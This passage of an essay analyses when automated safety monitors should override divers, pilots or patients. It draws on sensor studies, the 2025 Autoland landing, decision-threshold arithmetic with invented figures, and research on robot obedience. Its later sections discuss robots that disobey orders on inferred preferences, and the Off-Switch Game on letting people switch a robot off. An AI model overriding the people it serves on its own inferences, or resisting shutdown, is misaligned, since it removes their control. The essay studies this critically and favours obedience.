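The second inference, from the body to the mind, is even weaker. The card-naming experiment showed that the same saturation affects people very differently. At 82%, one diver may already have stopped responding while another is managing well. Cold, tiredness and workload can also impair thinking without lowering oxygen saturation. For narcosis, the 2024 review lists only two bodily measures, the brain's electrical activity and the *critical flicker fusion frequency*, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. A monitor that measured only heart rate and oxygen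 would probably miss a badly narcotised diver.

The third inference is different because capacity depends on the decision. A diver whose reactions have slowed by half a second may still grasp the danger, while a diver who reacts at normal speed may be convinced that a nearly empty cylinder is full, and so be unable to weigh staying against leaving. A monitor that judged capacity by reaction time would rank these two divers in the wrong order. To do better, it would need some information about what the diver is deciding and what they believe.

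Errors also build up along the chain. If each inference were right nine times out of ten, and the errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time. Claiming that a monitor can detect unconsciousness is far more modest than claiming it can detect poor judgement, because an unconscious person cannot make any decision and nothing further has to be inferred about their capacity.

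### How well diver sensors work now

Most published tests of diver sensors concern only the first inference. The most detailed is *A methodological framework for validating a multi-domain physiological sensor for divers* (Beatty, Tumperi and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of a prototype chest sensor. Two companies have also presented results at a US military health conference. *TacDIVE* (Neville, Farrell and Phillips) describes a sensor worn in a glove, and *Development of a Submersible Multi-modal Physiological Monitoring System for Enhanced Diver Safety* (Critcher, 2026) describes another chest sensor.

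| Device | People and setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype chest sensor (Beatty and colleagues, 2026) | 11 people on dry land, 6 in a dry pressure chamber and 11 in a freshwater pool 7.6 metres deep | Good average agreement on heart rate on land, but data too poor for a detailed comparison under pressure or in water |
| Glove (*TacDIVE*) | An unstated number of people in a laboratory and a pool | Heart rate usually within 1–2 beats a minute of reference devices, and oxygen saturation off by 4–5% on average |
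| Chest sensor (Critcher) | No people, only simulated signals in a saltwater pressure chamber | Stable readings under pressure |

In the 2026 pilot, the prototype's heart rate readings on land differed on average by about one beat a minute from those of a commercial chest strap and by about seven from those of a research-grade instrument. Individual readings differed much more. In comparisons among the three devices, the range expected to contain 95% of the differences extended as far as 24 beats a minute, although engineers usually want no more than ten.

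The water also made the adhesive patches swell and shift, which degraded the heart signal, especially while the divers were working. All the devices lost their Bluetooth connection when submerged, so the researchers had to retrieve the recordings afterwards. A monitor that relied on Bluetooth could not have warned a supervisor during the dive. The prototype's optical pulse sensor failed in several sessions, and its skin thermometer did not work at all. Beatty and colleagues were looking for faults in an early device, not estimating its accuracy, so we can infer little from these results about what a finished product could do.

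The glove apparently did better in the pool, but its results come from a company poster that omits the number of people tested. Its error in oxygen saturation is also large enough that a diver at 88% could appear to be at 93%, on the safe side of the usual 90% threshold.

Even a sensor that stays firmly attached would be hard to validate. Researchers normally check a new sensor against a trusted one, but Critcher notes that no clinical-grade instrument can serve as the comparison at depth. There are also no agreed normal ranges for healthy divers that account for depth, breathing gas and fitness. When a reading looks odd, it may be impossible to tell whether the diver or the sensor has changed. Comparing each diver with their own earlier dives would help with differences between people, but not with a sensor that behaves differently in water.

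The 2026 pilot also included a small test of thinking. People in the pressure chamber saw red or green circles on either side of a screen and had to press a key according to the circle's colour, ignoring its position. A burst of slow brain activity normally follows an error and is thought to reflect the brain registering it. Beatty and colleagues saw this burst at a pressure equivalent to a depth of 7.6 metres, but it seemed weaker at the equivalent of 18 metres. If this difference held up, it could help a monitor detect errors that divers miss. But six people are far too few to establish it, and they were sitting in a dry chamber with electrodes on their heads.

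### Cars that must detect impaired drivers

Section 24220 of the 2021 U.S. Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act calls for a similar inference on a much larger scale. It directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require impairment detection in new passenger cars. According to The Dallas Express, the system must work passively, by detecting blood alcohol or monitoring the driver's performance, and must prevent or limit driving if it finds impairment.

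NHTSA missed the law's November 2024 deadline for the rule, so the department must report to Congress every year on why there is no standard (NHTSA, 2024). In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA had already listed the main unsolved problems: telling alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart, avoiding false positives, and choosing what the car should do. The first is the same problem as the diver's. A drowsy driver may need a rest stop and a distracted one only a chime, so detecting "impairment" in general is little help in choosing the response.

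NHTSA's latest account is its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. In a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian, NHTSA worries that the technology would wrongly stop or limit drivers, or fail to stop impaired ones, in millions of cases a year. It knows of no technology claimed to come "anywhere close" to the accuracy needed.

Opponents call the requirement a "kill switch". According to Hoodline (2026), they fear surveillance, false alarms and cars that won't move in an emergency. On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie to cut off funding for the rule, by 268 votes to 164. *Defining “Impairment”* (uncoveredinvestigates) also describes a proposed No Kill Switches in Cars Act, which would bar federal requirements for technology that can disable vehicles remotely. The nickname is somewhat misleading,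 since section 24220 does not call for a remote switch and the car itself would do the detecting. But a false alarm from the car's own system could still strand someone fleeing a wildfire.

Drink-driving law does not require anyone to show that a driver lacks capacity. A driver above the blood alcohol limit may not drive, however well they hold their drink. The danger to others justifies this rule, but it usually will not justify imposing a similar limit on a diver. A diver could still agree beforehand that the monitor may act below a certain oxygen reading, whatever their state of mind at the time. The monitor would then be acting on that agreement, and its makers would not have to claim that it had diagnosed incapacity.

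### Asking the person: the wearable defibrillator

A monitor can check whether a person responds to a prompt instead of inferring everything from passive signals. The best-established example is the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator, a vest for people at temporary risk of a fatal heart rhythm. When the vest detects such a rhythm, it vibrates and sounds an alarm that grows louder, and a recorded voice warns bystanders of a shock. A conscious wearer can hold down two buttons to delay the shock. If the wearer passes out, they let go of the buttons and the vest can deliver the shock. The sequence normally takes less than a minute.

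Inappropriate shocks are rare but do occur. *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Jeffrey Olgin and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial in people who had recently had a heart attack. Of the 1,524 people assigned to the vest, 20 (1.3%) received an appropriate shock and nine (0.6%) an inappropriate one. In a registry of 2,000 patients, reported by Valentina Kutyifa and colleagues in 2015, 22 people were shocked appropriately and ten inappropriately. The vest therefore shocked about one person by mistake for every two it shocked correctly, even with the buttons available. Many of those shocked by mistake were presumably conscious, or asleep and able to wake, and could in principle have stopped the shock.

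A capable person may fail the check because they panic, sleep through the first alarm, have their hands full, do not understand what the alarm means, or are too weak to hold the buttons. Each of these leads to a false override. The opposite error occurs when someone who needs help passes the check. A confused wearer may press the buttons out of habit, particularly after a run of false alarms. A bystander may press them to silence the noise, which is why the manufacturer tells everyone but the wearer to leave them alone.

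The check suits the vest because whether a person needs a shock is closely tied to whether they are conscious. The deadliest rhythms usually knock a person out within seconds, so someone who can hold two buttons probably doesn't need a shock at that moment. In diving, pressing a button is good evidence that a person is awake but rather poor evidence that they can still decide. The divers who missed their own hypoxia in the virtual dive but still obeyed the warning light would have passed a simple response check.

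### The Autoland landing of December 2025

Response checks can also mislead because a capable person may choose not to respond, as the first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland showed. Autoland takes over a light aircraft and lands it when the pilot is incapacitated. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and in some circumstances it starts automatically.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air was flying from Aspen, Colorado, to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, the cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. The low cabin pressure triggered Garmin's emergency descent feature. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*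 explains that this feature lowers the aircraft to 15,000 feet, and that Autoland follows if the pilots do not intervene.

The two pilots did not intervene. Autoland selected the airport, flew there, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed at about 2:20 p.m. Neither man needed medical treatment, which reportedly puzzled the local fire department. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then said the pilots had been fit throughout. In a statement quoted by The Air Current, it said they had left the system on "due to the complexity of the specific situation". Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the operator attributed the early, incorrect reports of incapacitated pilots to the automated messages.

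The operator stands to benefit from this version, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account. But another pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, which gives the operator's version some independent support. They would have had to cancel Autoland to use any other frequency. At least one pilot was therefore awake and coherent, although a short radio call can't show how well he was thinking.

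The system had inferred incapacity from low cabin pressure and the lack of a cancellation, neither of which is a measurement of the pilots' condition. Low cabin pressure would soon have disabled people without oxygen, but these pilots were wearing masks. They could have been unconscious or content to let the system continue, and the equipment could not tell which. It nevertheless reported to air traffic control that the pilot was incapacitated, although "no response from the pilot" would have been closer to what it had detected.

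The mistake did little harm here, because the pilots accepted the intervention. It could matter more in other cases, because the argument that Autoland is safe enough also assumes that the pilot is incapacitated. Phil Straub of Garmin told The Air Current that a flight which loses its pilots has a very poor chance of ending well. On that basis, regulators held Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems. For instance, it cannot abandon a bad approach and try again. The lower standard is reasonable if the alternative is a crash, but much less obviously so if a competent pilot could land the plane. Similarly, showing that an automatic ascent is better than leaving an unconscious diver underwater would not show that it is safe for a diver who could have dealt with the problem.

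The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board said it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Neither appears to have published findings since. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October that this was still the only recorded real-world activation. Autoland was built for incapacitated pilots, but by all accounts the pilots of the aircraft it landed were not incapacitated.

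### A response check for the diver

A diver's monitor probably needs two checks. The first would only establish whether the diver is conscious and responsive. It could vibrate against the skin as well as show a light, since the water may be dark, and it should accept more than one kind of answer. A diver with both hands on a tool or a trapped teammate can't reach a button, but might be able to bite twice on a switch in the mouthpiece. If there is still no response, the monitor should report only that the diver hasn't answered to the supervisor and teammates, who may know that the diver is busy.

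The first check is useless for the diver who agreed on deck to an ascent and then fights it at depth, because anyone fighting an ascent is plainly conscious. The instruction "ignore my objections only if I also fail the response check" therefore needs a second check, which tests whether the diver understands the situation. The display might state the danger, announce an ascent in 20 seconds, and ask the diver to choose a reason for stopping it: an unfinished decompression stop, a teammate in trouble, a suspected sensor fault, or something else. If the options changed places each time, a diver pressing from habit would often choose a reason that made no sense, such as a decompression stop on a dive that required none.

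This kind of question comes closer to measuring capacity than any of the passive signals do, because it concerns the actual decision and requires the diver to take in a fact and respond to it. But reading and choosing take time that a diver on a failing rebreather may not have, and more divers who are capable but cold or distracted will get a harder question wrong. Such a question also will not expose every false belief. A narcotised diver may sincerely select "sensor fault" because everything feels fine, and a sober diver with a faulty sensor would give the same answer.

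The monitor could sometimes tell these two apart by checking a second oxygen sensor or asking a teammate to look at the diver's gauges. If it can't, the fairest description of the diver is "responsive, capacity uncertain". The designer should make this a separate output from "capable" and "incapable", so that the diver and the navy can agree before the dive on what should happen when it appears.

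## Setting the threshold at which the monitor acts

A monitor can only estimate the probability that a diver cannot decide, so someone has to choose beforehand how high that probability must be before the monitor starts an ascent. The monitor will force capable divers to the surface if the threshold is too low, and some incapacitated divers will drown if it is too high. Doctors face a similar choice when they must treat a patient before they know what is wrong, and their rule needs only a small change to fit the diver.

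### Deriving the rule

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the medical rule for when to treat to a 1975 paper by the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Treatment benefits someone who has the disease and harms someone who does not. Under the rule, a doctor should treat once the disease is likely enough for the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm.

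To apply this to the diver, suppose for now that every diver is either incapacitated and in mortal danger, or capable and safe. The rule then needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the diver is incapacitated.
- B is the benefit of acting if the diver is incapacitated.
- H is the physical harm of acting if the diver is capable.
- A is the extra weight given to wronging a capable person by overriding them.

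Pauker and Kassirer's rule has no A, because they were concerned with the effects of treatment on health. With A included, acting brings a benefit of B with probability p and a cost of H + A with probability 1 − p. The monitor should therefore act when

p × B > (1 − p) × (H + A)

which rearranges to

p > (H + A) / (H + A + B)

If the benefit of acting when it is needed equals the harm of acting when it is not, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. This is why doctors reasonably give antibiotics for suspected meningitis before the test results arrive, although many of those patients turn out not to have it.

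### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A navy makes 100,000 dives a year, and a diver becomes incapacitated on ten of them. The monitor detects 98% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other dives.

In a year, the monitor raises about ten correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms are correct. Capable divers outnumber incapacitated ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a small error rate among capable divers produces nearly all the alarms.

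Let one unit be the difference between a diver's life and death. Suppose B is 0.6, meaning that an ascent raises an incapacitated diver's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, and H is 0.02, meaning that a forced ascent kills one capable diver in fifty or causes injuries that are as bad in total. If A is zero, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.62, or 3.2%. The monitor should not start an ascent on the alarm alone, because a navy that allowed this would save about six divers a year and lose about twenty.

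A response check changes the result. Suppose all the incapacitated divers miss the check, and so do 5% of the capable divers who set off a false alarm. That leaves about ten incapacitated divers and 50 capable ones. The probability of incapacity rises to 16%, well above the 3.2% threshold, so the monitor should act. The navy would still save about six divers a year but would lose only one.

These totals do not include the wrong done to the 50 capable divers. If A is more than about 0.1, the threshold rises above 16% and the monitor should not act even after a missed check. At 0.1, overriding ten capable divers is as bad as letting one diver die. Some people will find 0.1 far too high and others far too low, and an engineer probably cannot settle the matter for them.

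A second check could matter more than the exact value of A. If only one in ten of those 50 capable divers also missed the second check, five would remain, and the probability of incapacity would rise to 66%. The monitor should then act even if wronging a capable diver were as bad as a death. But this assumes that waiting for the second check does no harm, which is unlikely underwater.

### Allowing for the cost of delay

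In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to cases where the doctor can run a test first. They derived two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat at once, because the risks of testing outweigh the value of what it might reveal. Between them, the doctor should test and act on the result.

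A response check is a test whose main risk is delay. Suppose waiting for an answer lowers B from 0.6 to 0.5, A is zero, and the other numbers are unchanged. The monitor should then do nothing if the probability of incapacity is below about 0.2%, ask the diver if it is between 0.2% and 16%, and act at once if it is higher. The monitor should therefore ask after an alarm that is right 1% of the time. If several sensors indicate that the diver is convulsing, the probability of incapacity may be high enough to act without asking, although how best to rescue a convulsing diver is a separate medical question.

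If A rises to 0.05, the range in which the monitor should ask runs from about 0.7% to 40%. In this example, giving more weight to autonomy mostly means that the monitor should ask in cases where it would otherwise have acted at once, and seldom means that it should leave the diver alone.

### Different thresholds for different responses

Responses milder than an ascent have lower thresholds because they cost a capable diver much less. The figures in this table are also invented.

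| Response | Benefit if incapacitated (B) | Cost if capable (H + A) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the diver | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Call a teammate | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| Start an ascent, with A at zero | 0.6 | 0.02 | 3.2% |
| Start an ascent, with A at 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 17% |

With these numbers, an alarm that is right 1% of the time justifies a warning or a call for help, but not an ascent.

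The benefits of an ascent and a teammate's help also overlap. If a teammate is already on the way and will provide half the benefit of an ascent, the ascent adds only 0.3, and its threshold rises from 3.2% to 6.3%. A monitor should therefore require stronger evidence to start an ascent when good help is close than when the diver is alone.

### What the example assumes

The most doubtful assumption is probably that only 5% of the capable divers with a false alarm will miss the check. Hard work may set off the false alarm, and it also makes a diver more likely to miss the check. If 30% missed it, the probability of incapacity after a missed check would fall back to about 3%, just below the threshold. A navy would therefore need to measure the miss rate among divers who have had false alarms. Tests on rested volunteers in a pool would probably give a figure much too low.

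The example also assumes that every incapacitated diver misses the check, although a badly confused diver may still press a button. If three in ten incapacitated divers passed, the probability after a missed check would fall only to 12%, so acting would still be justified under the rule. But the monitor would fail to help about three of the ten divers who needed it. Designers who look only at how often the monitor is right when it acts could easily overlook these missed cases.

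The probability also depends on the kind of dive. If incapacity were ten times as common on dives with an old rebreather, the same alarm would be right about 9% of the time, and with A at zero the alarm would justify an ascent without any check. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that risk estimates always come from groups and nobody can know an individual's risk exactly. The best a designer can do is choose a group that closely resembles the diver.

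They also warn against counting the same risk twice. Suppose B is only 0.6 partly because teammates rescue some incapacitated divers without the monitor's help. If the engineers then define "incapacitated" as "would have died without the monitor", p already excludes those divers. Keeping B at 0.6 would account for the teammates' rescues twice and make the threshold too high.

Finally, the example uses the same weights for everyone, but the threshold can depend heavily on a patient's own weights. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider patients who have had one blood clot and could take a drug to prevent another, at the risk of serious bleeding. They calculate that a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%. With the same evidence about the drug, the threshold is 0.3% for a patient who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed.

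Divers could also choose their own thresholds, although few could put a number on A. The doctor who goes through the consent form might instead ask how many mistaken ascents the diver would accept for each one that brings up an incapacitated diver. An answer of five gives a threshold of one in six, or 17%. The ascents in the example, at 16%, would fall just below that threshold.

### Protection and false activations in light aircraft

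The diver's numbers are invented, but researchers have measured both kinds of error in a system for light aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluates software that NASA designed to take over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study. Military jets such as the F-16 already have automatic systems of this kind, but light aircraft do not.

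The software continuously predicts three escape routes: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It compares each route with a map of the terrain and takes control only when the last usable route is about to come within 50 feet of the ground. This leaves the pilot in charge for as long as possible.

To measure how well the software protected aircraft, the researchers simulated 64,493 flights of a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, over southern California. The flights began low over the terrain, some in a steep bank. The software intervened 49,804 times, and the aircraft avoided hitting the ground in 98.45% of those cases. Many of the failures happened at very low speed over mountains.

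To measure unnecessary interventions, the researchers calculated when the software would have taken over on real flights, using position data that Cessna 172s had broadcast near Los Angeles between January and April 2021. It would have intervened at least once on 34% of 8,241 flight segments, and 6,757 times in 3,377 hours of flying, or about twice an hour. Most of these interventions would have been near runways, where pilots often practise touching down and taking off again. The researchers judged a few to be warranted, on a flight where the pilot was practising emergency landings. Errors in the recorded position or altitude caused some of the others.

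The 98% comes from simulations in which most of the aircraft were heading for trouble, while the 34% comes from real data in which nearly all of them were safe. In ordinary flying, the software would nearly always have been wrong to take over, though someone who saw only the 98% might expect it to be right nearly every time. Interrupting a landing can also be dangerous, so this version was surely acting below any sensible threshold near runways.

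The software is already designed to prevent this by not intervening inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the March data, this raised the share of flight segments with no intervention from 40% to 66%. It failed when pilots drifted slightly outside a rectangle and when they took off from a field missing from the database. Hook and colleagues suggest not intervening anywhere within a set distance of a runway. That would presumably prevent many more false activations, but it would also remove protection from a pilot who is about to crash just short of the runway. A diver's monitor that did not intervene during decompression stops would involve the same trade-off.

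False activations can also lead people to switch the monitor off, which removes its protection. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* describes a "Do Not Interfere" design requirement, which exists partly because pilots switch off systems that constantly interrupt them. In the diver example with one response check, a diver who switched the monitor off for 100 dives after a false ascent would lose only about 0.005 in expected protection, on the scale where a life is 1. But if false ascents led the whole navy to abandon the monitor, the navy would lose nearly five lives a year. A designer who counts only the harm to the diver in each false ascent may therefore set the threshold too low.

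### A medication robot that learned when to accept a refusal

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a robot that gives respect for autonomy a score, much as the threshold rule gives it a weight. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how the robot reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot decides whether to accept the refusal, remind the patient again or notify an overseer, usually a doctor.

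The robot balances three duties: ensuring that the patient benefits from the medicine, preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur, and the greatest good that taking it could do and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each option satisfies or violates each duty as time passes. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

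The Andersons used a learning program to set the balance between the duties instead of choosing it themselves. They gave the program some cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer, and it worked out a general principle that fitted those cases. In an early version with 18 possible cases, the program learned from 4 and then gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14.

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) scores a case in which a patient refuses a drug that would only make them a little more comfortable. Notifying the overseer scores +1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, not notifying scores −1 and +2, and neither option does any harm. Based on these scores, the robot should accept the refusal.

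The earlier version of the principle is a form of soft paternalism, but the later version allows hard paternalism. The earlier one, quoted by Hooker and Kim, lets a health worker challenge a patient's decision only if the decision "isn't fully autonomous" and accepting it would cause harm or a serious loss of benefit. The robot in *Robot Be Good* follows the later version. It is designed on the assumption that its patients are competent adults, and it challenges them whenever accepting a refusal would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect their welfare. Hard paternalism may be tolerable in a robot that can only repeat reminders and send emails, but it would be much harder to defend in a monitor that can start an ascent.

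Because the harm from a missed dose grows with time, the robot can accept a patient's refusal at first and respond more strongly later. The diver's monitor could usefully do the same when carbon dioxide builds up slowly. But the robot does not estimate how likely a patient is to be confused, so its method cannot replace the threshold rule for a diver whose capacity is in doubt.

The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz on a robot with a wider range of tasks. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) reports that they ran this approach on both a simulated and a real robot. In related work, the Andersons scored a warning as a small intrusion on autonomy and notifying someone as a larger one, which fits the idea of a separate threshold for each response.

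### Whether a right can be a weight

Hooker and Kim think it is a mistake to score autonomy at all. They imagine a company that gives false evidence against a manager, sending the manager to prison, to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to rule this out, whereas −2 is enough with only one shareholder. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the manager's autonomy should be worth more when more people would profit from violating it.

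The same problem affects A once a capable diver can also be in danger, which the worked example excluded. If A is 0.1, the calculation comes out in favour of forcing a diver to ascend even when they are knowingly risking death to free a trapped teammate, as long as the ascent lowers the diver's overall risk of death by more than ten percentage points.

A single weight apparently cannot both protect capable people who refuse help and allow the rescue of people whose capacity is in doubt. Setting the weight A at 1, which makes overriding a capable person as bad as a death, would protect every capable diver who refuses. But it would also put the threshold in the worked example at 63%, so the monitor would leave a diver underwater after a missed check, when the probability of incapacity is 16%.

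It seems better to separate the two. If there is good evidence that a capable diver is refusing rescue, the monitor should respect the refusal without weighing it against other factors, as Groll's argument requires. Then A should cover only the risk of mistaking a capable diver for an incapacitated one, some of which the monitor must accept if it is ever to rescue anyone.

This still leaves open how much risk of a mistake is acceptable. In the worked example, the probability that a diver lacks capacity after a missed check is only 16%, so about five in six of the resulting ascents would be false overrides. English law decides capacity on the balance of probabilities, so incapacity would have to be more likely than not. But Lord Donaldson's remark that doubt should be resolved in favour of preserving life would support a lower threshold. A reasonable compromise is to require a probability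 above 50% for an automatic ascent unless the diver has agreed beforehand to a lower one. Below 50%, the monitor could still warn the diver and call for help.

Hooker and Kim propose a different test, based on what people plan to do and under what conditions. Suppose someone plans to cross a road as soon as no cars are coming. Pulling them back from an empty road interferes with that plan, but pulling them out of the way of a car they haven't seen doesn't, because they never planned to walk in front of one. Similarly, if a diver meant to stay down only while the gas was safe, and the gas has failed without the diver noticing, bringing the diver up need not interfere with the plan. This reasoning resembles Mill's about the walker on the unsafe bridge, and it doesn't require anyone to put a number on autonomy.

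In their view, consent works similarly. A patient who has freely given informed consent to reports of missed doses can take the reporting into account when deciding whether to refuse a dose.

They also argue that notifying an overseer does not in itself violate autonomy, because a wish for secrecy is only a preference and not a plan of action. This argument seems hasty, since people do make plans to keep their medical affairs private, and a diver may have a serious reason for not wanting a commander to see every lapse. The larger difficulty is practical, because the monitor needs the diver's plan to apply their test, including conditions the diver may never have stated.

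### When inferring a person's wishes works better than obeying them

A monitor could try to learn those conditions from what the diver does. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot that infers what a person wants serves them better than one that simply follows orders.

In their model, a person repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which can follow each order or do something else. Every possible action has certain features, and its value to the person is the sum of those features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. Only the person knows these weights, so the robot has to infer them from the orders.

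The person sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that they order a particular action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to them and β measures how erratic they are. If β is close to zero, they nearly always order the best action. As β grows, their orders become almost random.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as how much more value, on average, the person gets from the robot's choice than from their own order. An obedient robot has an advantage of zero. They prove that the advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model and makes the best possible inferences. Such a robot always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. Over many orders, it learns what the person cares about and can recognise an order that does not fit. The more erratic the person is, the larger the advantage the robot can eventually gain by disobeying,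 but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

A wrong model can reverse this result. In simulations with ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some that the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with an obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features had a much milder effect. The robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

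Suppose a diver's monitor tracks depth, remaining gas and time, but not teammates. If a diver stays beside a trapped teammate while the gas runs low, this would look like an obvious mistake, because no weighting of depth, gas and time makes staying the best choice. The monitor would therefore be most likely to overrule the diver in exactly the cases where it lacks the relevant fact. The aircraft software made a similar error when it classified a take-off from an unrecorded field as a dangerous approach to the ground. Designers therefore have good reason to include every consideration that might matter to a diver, even if many of them rarely do.

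The model fits an impaired diver poorly in some respects. It treats mistakes as random, but narcosis can produce the same mistake repeatedly. A diver who consistently but wrongly believes there is plenty of gas may look like one who consistently prefers to stay down. Milli and colleagues accept that real people do not err in the simple way they assume. They also keep β constant, whereas a diver may be reasonable on deck and badly confused twenty minutes later. A monitor would do better to learn a diver's preferences from dives on which nothing went wrong.

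There is also a moral objection to Milli and colleagues' measure of success, which is how much value the person gets. By this measure, a robot could succeed by overruling a competent person whenever it predicted their interests better than they did. If a capable diver's refusal is decisive, the result at most supports using a robot's predictions to advise capable divers, or to choose for divers who can no longer decide.

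*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found that a robot's willingness to let a person switch it off depends on how uncertain it is about what the person wants and on how rational the person is. *When Robots Say No* (2025) introduced a benchmark for what its title calls "empathic ethical disobedience". But even if a robot judged well when to refuse orders, that would not show it could be trusted to move people against their will, which is usually a bigger step.

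Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better, and they suggest a way to detect when a model is missing something. The robot obeys a set number of orders, ten in their simulation, and records how often it would have chosen the ordered action if it had seen only that one order. With the inference method they used, it should choose the same action nearly every time. If it doesn't, its model probably lacks a feature that matters to the person, and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulation, this protected the person when features were missing and had almost no downside when none were.

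A navy could similarly have the monitor record, over many ordinary dives, when it would have started an ascent. If it would often have brought up divers who knew what they were doing, the navy should limit it to warnings and calls for help until the designers find out what it is missing.

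## Dividing authority between the person, a remote supervisor and the machine

A monitor that only warns and calls for help relies on somebody else to respond in time. It makes sense to work out whether they can before arguing about who should be in charge, because the answer rules out some arrangements.

### Comparing the time left with the time a human needs

A remote supervisor has to notice an alarm, understand it and act on it, and the rescue itself then takes time. The supervisor can prevent the harm only if

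time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the rescue < time left

where "time left" is the time until the harm becomes irreversible.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a case in which the supervisor noticed and understood the problem almost at once. A student pilot blacked out in an F-16 fighter during a turn of more than 8g, in which he felt over eight times his normal weight. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was watching from another aircraft and radioed "Two recover" three times, but the student could not respond and O'Sullivan had no other way to help. The student was less than four seconds from death when an automatic system rolled the jet upright and made it climb. Such blackouts last 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15 seconds, according to The Aviationist's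 *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

People can be slow to act even when an emergency gives them more time. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of intensive care nurses who used a drug to raise patients' blood pressure. The nurses took a median of 32 minutes to reach the target, although their instructions were to adjust the dose every minute or two. Sriram and colleagues built an automatic controller that raised the blood pressure of anaesthetised pigs by a set amount in a little over two minutes. The comparison favours the machine, because the pigs' blood pressure only had to rise by that amount, and the pressure never settled within the target range.

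A diver's emergency may fall between these two. Suppose, using invented figures, that a failing rebreather leaves a diver three minutes before lasting brain damage, and the diver can ascend at ten metres a minute. From 20 metres the ascent takes two minutes, which leaves one minute for the supervisor. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice, 30 to understand and 10 to act, the diver reaches the surface with 10 seconds left. From 30 metres the ascent takes all three minutes, so even a machine that acted instantly would have no margin. At that depth the diver needs a remedy that works underwater, such as better gas, and it hardly matters who controls the ascent.

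The 10-second margin also assumes that the supervisor is watching only one diver and that the link works. A designer should calculate the margin from a slow supervisor's times in bad conditions, because an average time would not show many of the failures.

### From a warning to an action that nobody can stop

The monitor's possible responses range roughly from mild to strong. They differ in how much control they take from the diver and in what happens if nobody answers.

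| Response | For | Against | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the diver | The diver still decides | Useless if the diver is unconscious or ignores it | Nothing happens |
| Ask the diver | The answer is evidence of whether the diver can decide | It takes time and attention | The monitor has a reason to do more |
| Call a human | A human may know what the sensors can't detect | It costs the diver some privacy, and help may come too late | The diver waits |
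| Act unless someone vetoes it | It works when the diver is unconscious and the supervisor is out of reach | A busy diver may miss the chance to veto | The ascent starts |
| Act without a veto | A confused diver cannot cancel it | Nobody can correct a mistake | The ascent starts |

The principle of least restrictive means does not require the monitor to try each response in turn, since a convulsing diver cannot read a warning. The monitor can also warn, ask and call at the same time, because none of these interferes with the others.

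Requiring a supervisor's approval differs from allowing a veto mostly in what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor must approve an ascent, a broken link leaves the diver underwater, but if the supervisor can only veto it, the diver comes up. A veto therefore suits a diver who has agreed to an ascent and missed a response check, when the diver's silence probably means trouble. Approval is better when the evidence of incapacity is weak.

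Giving the diver the veto protects the diver's authority. A supervisor with the veto could block the machine's mistakes, but could also keep a diver down for the sake of the mission.

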